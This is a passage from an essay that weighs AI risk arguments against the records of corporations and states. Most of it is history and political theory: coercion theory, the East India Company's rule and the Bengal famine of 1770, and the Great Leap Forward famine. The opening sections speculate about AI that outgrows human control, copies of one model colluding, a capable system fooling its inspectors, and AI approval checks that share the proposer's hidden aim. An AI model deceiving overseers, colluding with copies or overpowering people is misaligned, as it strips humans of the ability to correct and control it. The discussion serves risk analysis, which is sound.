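Grace thinks customers may prefer such systems, since employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unexpected ways. Defenders of the basic case reply that this depends on the task. A system can drive a car across town by following familiar patterns, but a system that reliably does something all of humanity has failed to do must find a new method. Many new methods would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This is a good reason to expect some unpredictable AI. But a system could find a new drug without seeking control over the company that sells it, so difficulty does not by itself make a goal dangerous.

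### Systems that keep getting more capable

Another repair is to drop the idea that the danger begins with AI slightly above human level. On this view, developers will keep building more capable systems because people want things that are very hard to get, such as an end to all disease. Competition also makes tasks harder. If one political party has an AI that is excellent at placing election adverts, the other needs one that can beat it. Eventually people will want systems that can do things harder than overpowering humanity, and those systems will be able to overpower humanity too.

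Corporations have no obvious way to become that capable. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. It could hire more, but a larger staff would be harder to coordinate, and Walmart would still be competing with everyone it had not hired. The missing premise would then be that AI, unlike a corporation, can keep becoming more capable until it exceeds the combined capability of everyone trying to control it.

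Critics object that people's ability to control AI will grow as well. They can point to soldiers, whom better weapons have made more powerful. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a modern force could probably do it with far fewer. Further improvements in weapons would not necessarily let one soldier conquer the world, because other soldiers would have the new weapons too, and anyone planning a coup needs the help of people who may betray him. Similarly, people could use some AI systems to watch others, and an AI might do better by working within the law than by joining a risky revolt.

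The comparison is helpful as long as AI systems have different goals and do not trust one another. Copies of a single model might cooperate much more easily than soldiers do. One developer's systems might also improve so quickly that nothing else could oppose them. And people might not notice that they need to act, because a capable system could learn to satisfy its inspectors while doing something else. The makers of leaded petrol misled regulators for decades without any superhuman abilities. They lost in the end, which is some evidence that such deception can fail, but their opponents had all that time to prove them wrong.

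This premise therefore answers the charge that the argument proves too much, but it makes the argument depend on a forecast that AI will outgrow people's means of controlling it. The history of corporations can neither confirm nor refute that forecast. Grace's test forces defenders to state the forecast openly, but it gives no reason to think the forecast is false.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small improvements in AI could weaken human influence without any sudden takeover. Voters and consumers have some explicit control over governments and companies. People also have influence because economies and states depend on them. A company that treats everyone badly may run out of workers, and a government that does so may run out of soldiers. If AI does the work and the fighting, people lose much of that influence.

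On this account, the missing premise is as much about corporations as about AI. Companies have been tolerable partly because they are made up of people and depend on them. A company whose managers and workers were all AI systems would still legally be a company, but the record of past companies would be poor evidence about it. The premise does not require a superhuman strategist, but it does require that people who lose their jobs also lose their political power. They might use their votes to tax automated companies before that happened.

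### Nuclear weapons and other government risks

A different response to Grace is that she tested the argument on the wrong organisations. If the most powerful AI systems should pose the largest risks, so should the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Those of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Suppose that the inhabitants of another planet had never formed a group larger than a family and asked people on Earth whether it was safe to try. Telling them about Walmart but not about governments with armies would mislead them.

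Governments resemble both routes to catastrophe in the basic case for AI risk. Their nuclear arsenals could cause a disaster within hours, though perhaps not one that killed everybody. Governments have also come close to using these weapons by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported it as a malfunction. A less sceptical officer might have told his superiors that an attack had begun.

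Governments have also gained great power gradually, and some have caused disasters with it, including the famine of the Great Leap Forward. No government has ruled the whole world or lasted for ever, but both limits may depend on technology. A government with perfect surveillance and an army of machines might be much harder to escape or overthrow than any in the past.

Governments may also be the reason corporations have a fairly mild record. No company has a nuclear arsenal, perhaps because governments would not allow it. Some companies might well want one, and the East India Company had a private army when its government allowed it. Powerful governments also have a reason to restrain any company that threatens to rival them. If corporations had been the strongest organisations on Earth, they might have done many of the things governments have done.

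This weakens the reassurance in Grace's test. If a stronger organisation has been restraining companies, their record is weak evidence of what an unrestrained company would do. An AI more powerful than every government would have no stronger organisation to restrain it. *AI Researchers Don’t Understand the State*, an internet forum post, complains that people who think about AI for a living treat governments as background to a competition between companies. Some expect the winning company to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The post points out that this would require gaining control of every government on Earth, which governments may not allow.

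The example of governments does not show that the argument for AI risk is right, and it is unclear whether their record counts for or against it. Governments have built weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, as one would expect of powerful organisations with their own goals if the argument were right. But humanity has survived thousands of years of government, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

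Eighty years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, there would still be about a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one (0.99 to the power of 80). If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the figure would be 92%, about twice as high. The record is therefore a reason to be somewhat more optimistic, but it does not show whether the system is safe or has been moderately lucky.

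### What happens to someone who refuses

The claim that governments are more dangerous also depends on them having more coercive power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion calls the state's enforcement of law one of the clearest uses of coercion. The difference between a government and a large company is easiest to see when someone refuses to comply.

| What someone refuses to do | What a company can usually do by itself | What a state can do |
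|---|---|---|
| Pay for goods they have received | Stop supplying them | Seize their money or belongings for the seller |
| Do a task at work | Dismiss them | Dismiss its own staff, and imprison soldiers who disobey |
| Leave a flat when the lease ends | Refuse them another lease | Send officers to remove them |
| Pay income tax | Companies collect none of their own | Take the money from their wages, or imprison them |
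| Fight in a war | Companies cannot conscript anyone | Imprison them |

A company can seriously harm someone by refusing to deal with them, especially if it is the only employer in town. But it normally has to ask a court before it can take a person's belongings or remove them from a building, while a state can arrest a company's chief executive without the company's permission. Some companies employ guards who can throw out trespassers, but the guards may use only as much force as the state allows.

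A government's budget and a company's revenue are a poor measure of their relative power, though people sometimes compare them to show that companies have overtaken countries. Walmart's revenue is roughly $700 billion a year, while North Korea's whole economy probably produces a few tens of billions. Yet North Korea has nuclear weapons and prison camps, and Walmart can do little to people who never shop or work there.

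Revenue also exaggerates how much money a company can use as it likes. Suppose a retailer takes in $100 billion a year, pays its suppliers $75 billion and spends $20 billion on wages, rent and other costs, leaving $5 billion. A government with a budget of $100 billion may have promised $60 billion of it to pensioners, so its budget also overstates what it can spend freely. But the budget leaves out the government's power to make and enforce laws. A law closing the retailer on Sundays, for example, might cost the government almost nothing and the retailer billions in sales.

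### Whether property is a form of coercion

The legal theorist Robert Hale would have objected to the idea that a company merely offers or refuses a deal. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he replied to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to leave most economic decisions to individuals. Carver described the protection of property as stopping people from using force against owners. Hale pointed out that the law also forbids people to walk peacefully into someone else's empty field and plant potatoes there, and that the state will use force against anyone who persists.

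Hale's first example was a bag of peanuts, for which a customer pays five cents because the law forbids eating them without the owner's consent. The customer can go without peanuts, but a worker with no money still needs food. All existing food belongs to somebody, so the law forbids the worker to eat it. The law also forbids growing food on other people's land or making goods with their machines. The worker can escape these prohibitions only by getting money, which usually means accepting some employer's terms. Hale concluded that the law of property coerces people into working for factory owners.

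Workers have some power in return, because they can threaten to leave, and customers can threaten to keep their money. Hale described everyone's income as the price they receive for not carrying out such threats. He called ordinary bargaining "coercion" without meaning to condemn it, and thought people avoided the word because they assumed that anything coercive was wrong.

On the libertarian view, refusing to trade can never be coercion. Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, a chapter from a book by the economist Murray Rothbard, restricts the term to physical violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or justly held property. On this definition, an employer who dismisses a worker has only stopped buying that worker's labour. Hayek took a middle position, holding that dismissal could be coercive in a mining town or during severe unemployment. He also imagined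 an oasis where all but one spring had dried up, so the owner of the last spring could demand anything from people who needed its water to live.

Rothbard rejected both examples because the miners came to the town voluntarily and the owner of the spring did not cause the drought. He compared the owner to the only doctor in a town with an epidemic. If refusing to treat people were coercion, he argued, it would be right to force the doctor to work, which would be slavery. In general, he held that if B uses a gun to make A trade, either B is the aggressor or A's refusal was itself aggression, with no position in between.

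But someone can think that the owner of the spring has terrible power over the villagers, and that the remedy is a limit on the price of water, without thinking that the villagers may enslave a doctor. Rothbard's definition also relies on the word "justly". Guards who keep thirsty people away from the spring are defending property if the owner has a right to it, but committing aggression if it belongs to the village. Nobody can use the definition to decide who is coercing whom without first deciding who ought to own the water. Hale had already criticised this kind of circular reasoning.

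An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, warns other supporters of free markets against assuming that everything states do is coercive and everything markets do is voluntary. Under Rothbard's definition of coercion, a state that collects taxes is always an aggressor and a company that refuses a deal never is. He accepted this and concluded that no state is justified. Someone who doubts that states are more coercive than companies will not learn much from this definition, because it already assumes they are.

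Hale's account has the opposite fault. In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that the law also forbids taking someone's kidney without consent. If laws that exclude people from property make the owner coercive, then a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it. Zwolinski accepts that markets are coercive in a descriptive sense, but says that coercion matters more morally when people have few alternatives, when they stand to lose something vital and when power is in few hands. It therefore matters much less in a competitive market with a decent safety net than in a company town, where all three conditions hold.

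This approach makes it possible to compare companies and states without deciding the matter by definition. A parking fine is a minor use of state force, and the owner of the only well in a desert may have more power over people's lives than the official who issues the fine. But an employer with many competitors can threaten a worker with little more than the trouble of finding another job. A state that conscripts people puts their lives at risk, and they may be unable to leave the country. A state can usually do worse things than a company, to more people, who have fewer ways to escape.

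Hale's argument supports this conclusion, although he meant to show that private owners exercise coercion too. If an owner's power consists in being able to call on the state to keep others from using land and machines, then the force belongs to the state. He also wrote that moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would not change the amount of constraint, only who exercises it. His own account makes this doubtful, because he said that an employer's threat is stronger when other jobs are harder to find. A single owner of every factory, whether a government or a company, would therefore have more power over workers than many competing owners.

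### Whether governments answer to their citizens

Another objection is that coercive power matters less if the people who hold it are accountable for how they use it. A government is supposed to protect its citizens, and in a democracy they can vote it out. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, who may want only money. On this view, a government might use a dangerous AI more cautiously than a company would, keeping it in reserve as a deterrent.

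Elections are a real advantage of governments, but they protect people only partly. Many governments do not hold free elections. Where they do, foreigners and future generations cannot vote, even though nuclear weapons threaten both. The danger to someone living near a foreign missile base is an externality. Companies must answer to courts and regulators as well as to shareholders. Accountability makes a government less likely to misuse its power, but it does not reduce the harm the government could do if accountability failed.

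An official who ignores an election result still depends on soldiers, police and tax collectors, and may have to leave office if they refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this check could fail, in both economies and states, if rulers stopped needing people. Machines that did people's jobs would remove the check on governments and companies alike.

### States and companies as artificial agents

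If AI, companies and governments all belong to the same broad class, it makes less sense to compare AI with only one of the other two. Runciman (2023), a professor of politics, argues in *The Handover* that modern states and corporations are artificial agents that people built to overcome their own limitations. A state can declare war, for example, even though many of its citizens oppose it and none of them could fight it alone. Runciman dates the modern state from the seventeenth century and the modern corporation from the eighteenth and nineteenth. He credits them with helping to make people richer and longer-lived, in what he calls the First Singularity. (Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming transformation of human life by AI.) He also thinks they could destroy humanity, through war or by using up the natural world.

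Runciman compares modern states and companies with machines because the same design works with very different parts. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, but both have prospered with these institutions. Older organisations such as the Roman Empire were powerful but hard to copy elsewhere. The comparison helps explain why modern states and companies spread. It is less helpful for predicting what one of them will do in a crisis, when it can matter a great deal who holds which job. The Soviet warning system in 1983 was a machine inside a state, and the result depended on whether Petrov trusted it.

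Runciman's view shifts attention in the AI debate from whether machines will replace people to which existing artificial agents, states or companies, will control the machines. He expects states and companies to compete for that control, but he also raises the possibility that they will cooperate and leave most people out. A state would then gain new abilities, and a company would gain protection from competitors and courts. The mild record of companies and the accountability of democracies would offer little comfort, because both depend on organisations checking one another.

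*The state as a model for AI control and alignment* makes a more hopeful comparison. Elsner argues that superintelligence will most likely be a system of many agents working together, and that states already combine many different minds to achieve things no individual could. States therefore already have some of the problems people expect from AI. One is the principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another's behalf has different aims, as when a minister uses an office for private gain. Another is instrumental convergence, since states with very different ideologies all seek money, territory and security. If the comparison holds, centuries of thought about how to govern states should be useful for governing AI.

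Political thinkers have produced more ideas about controlling powerful organisations than about controlling powerful software. Constitutions divide power among courts, parliaments and ministries so that when officials overstep their authority, others can stop them. Developers could copy this arrangement by having some AI systems propose actions and others approve them. But the division works in a state because the people in its different parts have separate careers, loyalties and consciences. If the proposing and approving systems are copies of the same model, they may share the same mistake or hidden aim, and the approval could then provide no independent check.

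## The East India Company: a corporation with an army

The English East India Company helps to show whether the danger comes from the pursuit of profit or from the power to use force. This is hard to tell from most companies, which have no army, or from most governments, which have no shareholders. The Company traded in Asia for a century and a half with few soldiers, then conquered much of India while still trading for profit. In the 1830s it stopped trading but went on ruling until the British government took over in 1858.

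### How a trading firm came to rule

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the 218 merchants of the East India Company a charter that barred her other subjects from trading with Asia for 15 years. According to *The First Predator*, an essay in Open magazine, the charter did not mention ruling territory but did allow the merchants to wage war where necessary. At first they had little chance of winning one. The Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people, and the Company's trading posts had only a handful of guards. Indian weavers who disliked the prices it offered could sell to other merchants.

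In the eighteenth century the Mughal Empire broke up into competing states, and from the 1740s fighting between Britain and France spread to India. The Company began to recruit Indian soldiers and train them in European methods. In 1757 it went to war with the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, India's richest province. At the battle of Plassey, the Company's commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men and the nawab about 50,000, but several of the nawab's generals had agreed to change sides. The Company made one of them the new nawab and took £2.5 million from the defeated rulers. Clive went home with a fortune of £234,000.

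After another victory in 1764, the Company made the emperor grant it the right to collect taxes from about 30 million people in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The nawab's officials still ran the civil administration, but the Company now controlled the money and the strongest army. It used the taxes to pay soldiers, who could conquer more land to tax.

Estimates of the army's size vary. Figures in *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, add up to about 18,000 troops in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, and Open gives 260,000 for 1803, which it describes as twice the size of the British army. The higher figures may include irregular or allied troops. Open's comparison implies that Britain's army had about 130,000 men, in which case the Company's was larger even at 154,500. Most of the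 Company's soldiers were Indians, who joined for pay, pensions and land.

The British state helped the Company do this. It lent the Company regiments and spent heavily on naval and military operations to protect its conquests. When Parliament voted on whether Bengal's revenue belonged to the Company or the Crown, nearly a quarter of its members held Company shares, and the Company won. The government still required the Company to pay it £400,000 a year from 1767, and used the money to cut the tax on British landowners by a quarter (Bhambra, 2025, *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*).

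### The famine of 1769–70

Most of Bengal's rice came from a crop that grew in the summer rains and ripened in early winter. The rains of 1768 were poor, and in 1769 they stopped early, so the main crop failed across much of the north and west. By the end of 1769 rice cost twice as much as a year before, and in 1770 six times as much as in 1768. People starved through the spring and summer of 1770, and smallpox and other diseases killed many who were weak from hunger. In two badly affected districts, spinners and weavers, who had no grain of their own and could not afford to buy any, made up between a third and half of the dead.

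The Company's council in Calcutta knew about the drought by September 1769. In January 1770 its head, John Cartier, proposed cutting the land tax by about 7% in the worst-affected areas, but he changed his mind ten days later because people were still paying. When the spring harvest also failed, the council raised the tax for the coming year by 10%. It did pay for some relief, including almost half the cost of free rice in the nawab's capital. Similar schemes in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day, in a region of 30 million. A Company official obtained about 2,000 tonnes of rice from south-eastern Bengal, which had a surplus, but he sent it to the Company's troops and their dependants.

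Company officials estimated at the time that a third of the population, or about 10 million people, had died. Bhambra and many others repeat this figure, but the historian Rajat Datta puts the number at about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no figure of his own but thinks 10 million very unlikely. Nobody had taken a census, and many officials seldom left Calcutta. The few local reports came from atypical places. An empty village could also mean its people had moved to find food.

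The tax records are another clue to how many people died. *1930-1943* (Paul, 2024), a study of Bengal's later famine, finds that the famine of 1770 had no effect on the Company's revenue. A province that had lost a third of its people would have struggled to pay as much as before. Either the collectors took much more from the survivors, or fewer people died than the officials thought, or both.

Historians disagree about how much of the disaster to blame on the Company. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, attributes it to two years of erratic rainfall, made worse by smallpox. Bhambra puts more weight on revenue policy. The Company had raised land revenue by about 30% within a few years and sent much of Bengal's wealth abroad, which left less for relief. She also points out that Bengal had no serious famine on record under the Mughals, even after bad harvests in the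 1730s. But the surviving sources from before British rule are mostly travellers' tales and flattering accounts of rulers, which mention famines only in passing, so the lack of recorded famines is limited evidence. Datta rejects the idea that Indian famines had no economic cause before colonial taxes, since earlier states also taxed the poor heavily.

The division of government made relief harder. In a bad year, Indian rulers usually excused landlords from tax and expected them to pass the benefit on to the peasants. The Company did not know the landlords well enough to trust them to do this, and did not believe what the nawab's officials told it about conditions in the countryside.

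Private trading also made the shortage worse. The council ordered officials to stop anyone from cornering the grain market, but many of the Company's own employees and their Indian agents cornered it themselves. The council's restrictions on moving grain, meant to keep prices down, also did harm. Nobody can say how many deaths each cause accounts for. The drought caused the shortage of rice, and taxes, hoarding and the army's purchases help explain who went without.

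### Why merchants made bad rulers

Adam Smith argued in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a company of merchants has two conflicting interests when it governs a country. A ruler who lives on a land tax gains when his subjects produce more and sell it at good prices. A merchant who buys their goods to sell in Europe wants to get them cheap and to keep out anyone who would pay more. Smith thought the Company habitually acted as a merchant, although it stood to gain more as a ruler.

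Suppose a district produces £100,000 worth of goods a year and pays £30,000 of this in tax. The Company bans other buyers, which earns it an extra £5,000 from trade, but the lower prices it pays lead people to produce a third less. If tax revenue also falls by a third, the Company loses £10,000 in tax and ends up £5,000 worse off, while the district loses far more. Smith's own example was the Dutch company that ruled the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, which reportedly burned part of the crop in good years to keep prices high in Europe.

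The Company's employees had even less reason to care about Bengal. Their salaries were modest and their employers were months away by sea, so they traded on their own account regardless of their orders. The Company's monopoly covered only trade with Europe, but its employees also dealt in goods that Bengalis bought from one another, including food. Smith had heard that the head of a trading post would sometimes order a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow rice, supposedly to prevent a food shortage but really to raise the price of opium the official already owned. At other times officials had rice ploughed up to make room for poppies.

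Smith thought the owners oppressed Bengal mainly out of ignorance, because its prosperity was in their interest. But their employees hoped to make a fortune and go home, and once they had left they would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Better information would not have changed this, because they had no lasting stake in the welfare of the people they ruled. Smith was probably too generous to the owners, since a shareholder who planned to sell within a year had little more reason than a clerk to worry about Bengal's harvests ten years later.

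Smith insisted that he blamed the system rather than the men, and that their loudest critics would probably have behaved no better in their place. If so, sending out more honest officials would not have helped for long. Murphy (2022), in *The British East India Company*, asks whether the case is about the evils of monopoly or about an irresponsible ruler. Smith thought the two were connected. Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies*, argues that Smith wanted Parliament to abolish the monopoly and supervise the Company's government more closely, and that he thought the second reform required the first.

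### Rich employees and a nearly bankrupt firm

Two years after the famine, the Company was close to collapse. It had debts of £1.5 million and owed the government another £1 million in tax. In July 1772 the directors asked the Bank of England for a loan of £400,000, and a fortnight later for £300,000 more. By August they were privately telling ministers that they would need a further £1 million, while some of the Company's former employees were rich enough to buy seats in Parliament. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a doctoral dissertation, describes the Company as a mismanaged institution rather than the unstoppable corporation of popular history.

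The Company was a poor example of a single optimiser because, unlike the paperclip maximiser of the thought experiment, it had parts with conflicting goals. Its directors wanted revenue from Bengal, but the people they relied on to collect it pursued their own fortunes, often against orders.

Separate interests within an organisation can prevent harm that needs everyone's cooperation, but not harm that each member can do alone. In Bengal, the separate interests of the Company's staff made matters worse. During a famine, employees cornered the rice market for their own benefit, without orders from the directors in London, using authority that came from the Company's army.

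### How the state took control

Parliament rescued the Company in 1773 and demanded more control in return. The Regulating Act of that year put a governor-general and council in charge of the Company's Indian territories and created a royal court in Calcutta. An Act of 1784 gave a board of government ministers authority over its political and military decisions. Parliament put Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, on trial for corruption and other abuses but acquitted him in 1795.

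The Company lost its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and on trade with China in 1833, when it also stopped trading altogether. For the next quarter of a century it governed its territories and still had shareholders. In 1857 many of the Indian soldiers in its Bengal army rebelled, and civilians and local rulers joined them. The British suppressed the revolt with great violence, and in 1858 the Crown took over the Company's territories and what remained of its armies.

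The Company resisted regulation by lobbying but never used its army against Britain. Its directors lived in London, its officers were British, and it needed the government's charter, loans and navy. An organisation can therefore be stronger than most countries and still be unable to defy the government it depends on.

But this control did little for the people the Company ruled. Ninety-three years passed between the grant of Bengal's taxes and the end of Company rule. Parliament first intervened seriously when the Company ran out of money, and Indians could not vote for members of Parliament. Ministers gained a say in how the army was used, but they did not use that power to stop the Company's conquests. Most of the army's growth came after 1773, and by the mid-1850s the Company governed two-thirds of the subcontinent.

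### Famine under the Crown

Famines did not become rarer in the forty years after Company rule ended, though they should have if the pursuit of profit had been their main cause. Bhambra counts twelve famines in ninety years of Company rule, and reports that both famines and deaths increased substantially between 1860 and 1900. The famine of 1876–78 alone killed between 5.6 and 9.6 million people. Some of the apparent increase may come from better records, since officials began to document famines systematically only in the mid-nineteenth century.

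Roy argues that the government lacked the knowledge and money to cope with severe droughts. In *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), he points out that famine deaths fell sharply after 1900, although the British still ruled India. He credits railways that carried food more cheaply, better relief procedures and the control of diseases such as cholera. Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, replies that even if the government did learn from the famines, its policies may still have caused them.

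The government's own record suggests that a lack of means was only part of the problem. According to The Book Review India's *Timeless Hunger*, officials left rice imports to private traders during the famine of 1866. Despite high prices, the traders brought no rice into several parts of Bengal because they could see that starving people had no money to pay. The government imported grain itself in 1873–74, but in 1896–97 it again left imports to the market, although it had no dividends to pay and could have bought food for people who could not afford it.

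The last great famine under British rule, in Bengal in 1943, killed between 800,000 and 3.8 million people. Even Roy thinks the main cause was the purchase of food for the war, not a lack of means. Both he and Hickel hold a government responsible rather than a company. Roy blames Bengal's elected Indian ministers for failing to declare a famine or ask for relief, whereas Hickel blames Winston Churchill's government in London.

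### Profit with and without force

The Company wanted to buy low and sell high both before and after Plassey, but after the battle its agents could also tax people and forbid them to sell to anyone else. After 1858 the shareholders no longer had any part in government, but the power to coerce remained and the famines continued. The comparison is rough, because the weather, the population and the means of transport also changed. Still, the Company probably could not have done nearly as much harm in Bengal without its army.

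The profit motive still influenced how the Company and its employees used their power. A salaried tax collector with no opium to sell would have had no reason to order a peasant to plough up a rice field. According to Smith's argument, this is also why rule by merchants might be worse than rule by an ordinary king, who has no trading profit to protect at his subjects' expense.

The Company did not operate in a free market, so defenders of free markets can fairly object to its use as an example of one. It had a legal monopoly at home and used force against its suppliers abroad. But companies often stand to gain from escaping competition, and the Company did so with the help of a state. Governments may usually stop companies from arming themselves, but the British government gave this one the right to wage war, lent it troops and took a share of the proceeds.

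## The Great Leap Forward: a state pursuing output targets by force

The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed more people than any other famine in history. It followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that Mao Zedong, the leader of the ruling Communist Party, began in 1958 to industrialise the country rapidly. Shareholder payments and trading profit, which had concerned the East India Company, played no part in the famine. The government had already closed the private grain markets and ended private farming, but its officials still pursued a proxy, the harvest they reported to their superiors, and they took food by force to match their reports.

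### How the state collected grain

About four-fifths of the population worked in farming. By the end of 1958 most of them belonged to communes, large collective farms that owned the land, stored the harvest and fed people in communal kitchens. Peasants earned no wages, could not legally store their own grain and could not move away without permission. According to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015), this left the government as the only insurer against a bad harvest.

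Each autumn the state took a quota of grain from the communes, a practice officials called procurement. It used the grain to feed the cities, build up reserves and pay for imported industrial equipment. The central government set a quota for each province, and lower levels of government divided it among counties and communes. The state aimed to take nearly all the grain that villagers did not need for food or seed, so a commune's quota depended on how much the government thought the commune could grow.

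Officials had good reason to exaggerate. In 1957 the Party had begun to persecute nearly half a million people, many of them local officials, as "rightists". *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that people were labelled mainly for criticising official policies, especially grain procurement. Mao also promoted enthusiasts, and several provincial leaders lost their posts for being cautious.

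In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare, and other places soon claimed more. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that the highest claimed rice yield rose from about 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. Rice yields in China today average around 7 tonnes per hectare.

An official who reported an honest figure now looked lazy or disloyal compared with neighbouring officials. Many officials might have preferred everyone to report honestly, but it was dangerous to be the first. They were in a competition trap, competing for their superiors' approval rather than for customers.

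### What a false report did to a village

Suppose a commune harvests 100 tonnes of grain, its people need 60 tonnes to live until the next harvest, and the state takes 30% of whatever the commune reports. If its leader reports the true harvest, the state takes 30 tonnes and leaves 70. If the leader reports 150 tonnes, the state takes 45 and leaves 55, which is 5 tonnes less than the people need.

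If the leader had told a smaller lie and reported 133 tonnes, the commune would still have kept 60, so exaggerating may seem safe at first. But if the next harvest is only 85 tonnes and the leader again claims 150, the commune keeps 40, and the leader can't report the true figure without admitting the earlier lie.

Many officials were in this position by 1959. He and Wu describe how these officials accused farmers of hiding the missing grain, searched their homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. The state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, although the harvest had fallen by 13%.

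Once careers depended on the reported harvest, it became a poor guide to the real one, as Goodhart's law predicts. National figures were 88% too high in 1958 and 59% too high in 1959. The leaders in Beijing knew that local officials exaggerated, but greatly underestimated by how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the harvest would be 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst, but the actual harvest was about 200 million.

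The false figures also reduced the real harvest. Mao worried about what to do with so much grain and proposed planting less, and in 1959 farmers sowed about 10% less land. Tens of millions of them had already left the fields to make steel or work in the cities. China exported 4.16 million tonnes of grain in 1959, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. By the calorie figures that Meng and colleagues use, that grain would have given about 22 million people enough food for a year of heavy labour.

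Several studies have found more deaths where officials were under greater pressure. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, compared counties that the government had given different yield targets because of their location. A target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, found about one more death per thousand in provinces led by an alternate member of the Party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership, than in provinces led by a full member.

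He and Wu compared counties by the number of people persecuted as rightists. They estimate that a county with 226 victims would have had 28 deaths per thousand people in a famine year, compared with 26 in a similar county with 55 victims. The effect is small, but fear of another purge was presumably high everywhere, and a comparison between counties cannot measure the effect of fear they all shared.

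### Why places that grew more grain suffered more

Meng and colleagues found that the countryside as a whole still had enough food to prevent mass starvation. They studied 19 provinces with 77% of China's population. After procurement in 1959, rural people had enough grain for an average of 2,329 calories a day. The researchers estimate that this population, which included many children, needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to avoid mass deaths. The lower figure is very low, but the villages had more than enough grain to meet even the higher one. The margin would be smaller if the official harvest figures, which statisticians corrected after Mao's death, were still too high.

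If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far less than others. Meng and colleagues expected false reports to distort the harvest figures, so they estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. Provinces that grew more grain per person had about the same death rates as the rest in normal years, but higher death rates during the famine.

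The same was true within provinces. The researchers used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. Counties with better conditions for growing grain had fewer survivors among people born around the famine. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in a market economy, where places with the least food of their own tend to suffer most when a harvest fails.

Their explanation is that the government fixed quotas in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. They illustrate this with an example of two rural regions that each need 100 tonnes of grain and must also feed a city. The government expects a bad harvest one year in five and sets quotas that would, on average, give both regions and the city the same amount to eat.

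| Tonnes of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 |

After a bad harvest, the two regions together keep 201 tonnes, just enough for both. But people in A go hungry, although they grew far more than people in B, because the quotas stay the same when the harvest falls by 20%. A loses 50 tonnes and B only 34.

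Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths. They used a statistical model to predict how many extra deaths resulted from harvests falling short of the government's expectations, and divided that number by the extra deaths in the official figures. The estimate includes deaths from late relief as well as excessive procurement, because they could not separate the two in the data.

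Before the Great Leap, local leaders had often underreported their grain to keep more of it. Fixed quotas, which ignored the current year's report, were meant to give them less reason to lie. But an honest report of a bad harvest might then change nothing until the following year or later, because officials in Beijing often needed more than twelve months to verify a harvest.

Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was inherently rigid. When floods ruined crops in Hubei province in 1954, the government cut its quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent in grain from elsewhere. Quotas generally fell where harvests fell, except in 1959 and 1960, when the government believed the false reports. If they are right, honest reporting could have saved more lives than Meng and colleagues' account implies. Rigidity and false reporting also compound each other, because a quota based on an old and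 exaggerated harvest figure is worse than one with either fault alone.

In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) argues that poverty mattered too. He found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where harvests fell most. A region can grow a lot of grain per person and still be poor, so this need not contradict the finding about productive provinces. China was one of the world's poorest countries in 1957, and the same mistakes would probably have killed fewer people in a richer one.

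### How many people died

Most estimates of the death toll range from 16.5 to 45 million. Dublin Review of Books' *World History* mentions figures as low as two or three million, from Chinese defenders of Mao, and as high as fifty or sixty million, from some of his harshest critics. Ó Gráda gives 18 to 32.5 million as the range among specialist demographers. The historian Frank Dikötter reached at least 45 million by taking the highest of these figures and raising it, because Party archives often recorded more deaths than published local histories did.

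The estimates differ partly because local officials hid deaths and partly because nobody can count famine deaths directly. Researchers subtract the deaths they would expect without a famine from total deaths, so their estimates depend on the death rate they consider normal. China had about 650 million people, so raising the normal rate by one death per thousand removes about 2 million deaths from a three-year total. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate had been about 25 shortly after the Communists took power in 1949. A normal rate of 15 would lower the total by about 10 million.

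Disease kills most of the victims in most famines, but in China more of the victims starved. One likely reason is that the government had nearly eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera before 1958. That work saved many lives in the same decade that the government took the grain.

### Why nobody corrected the mistake

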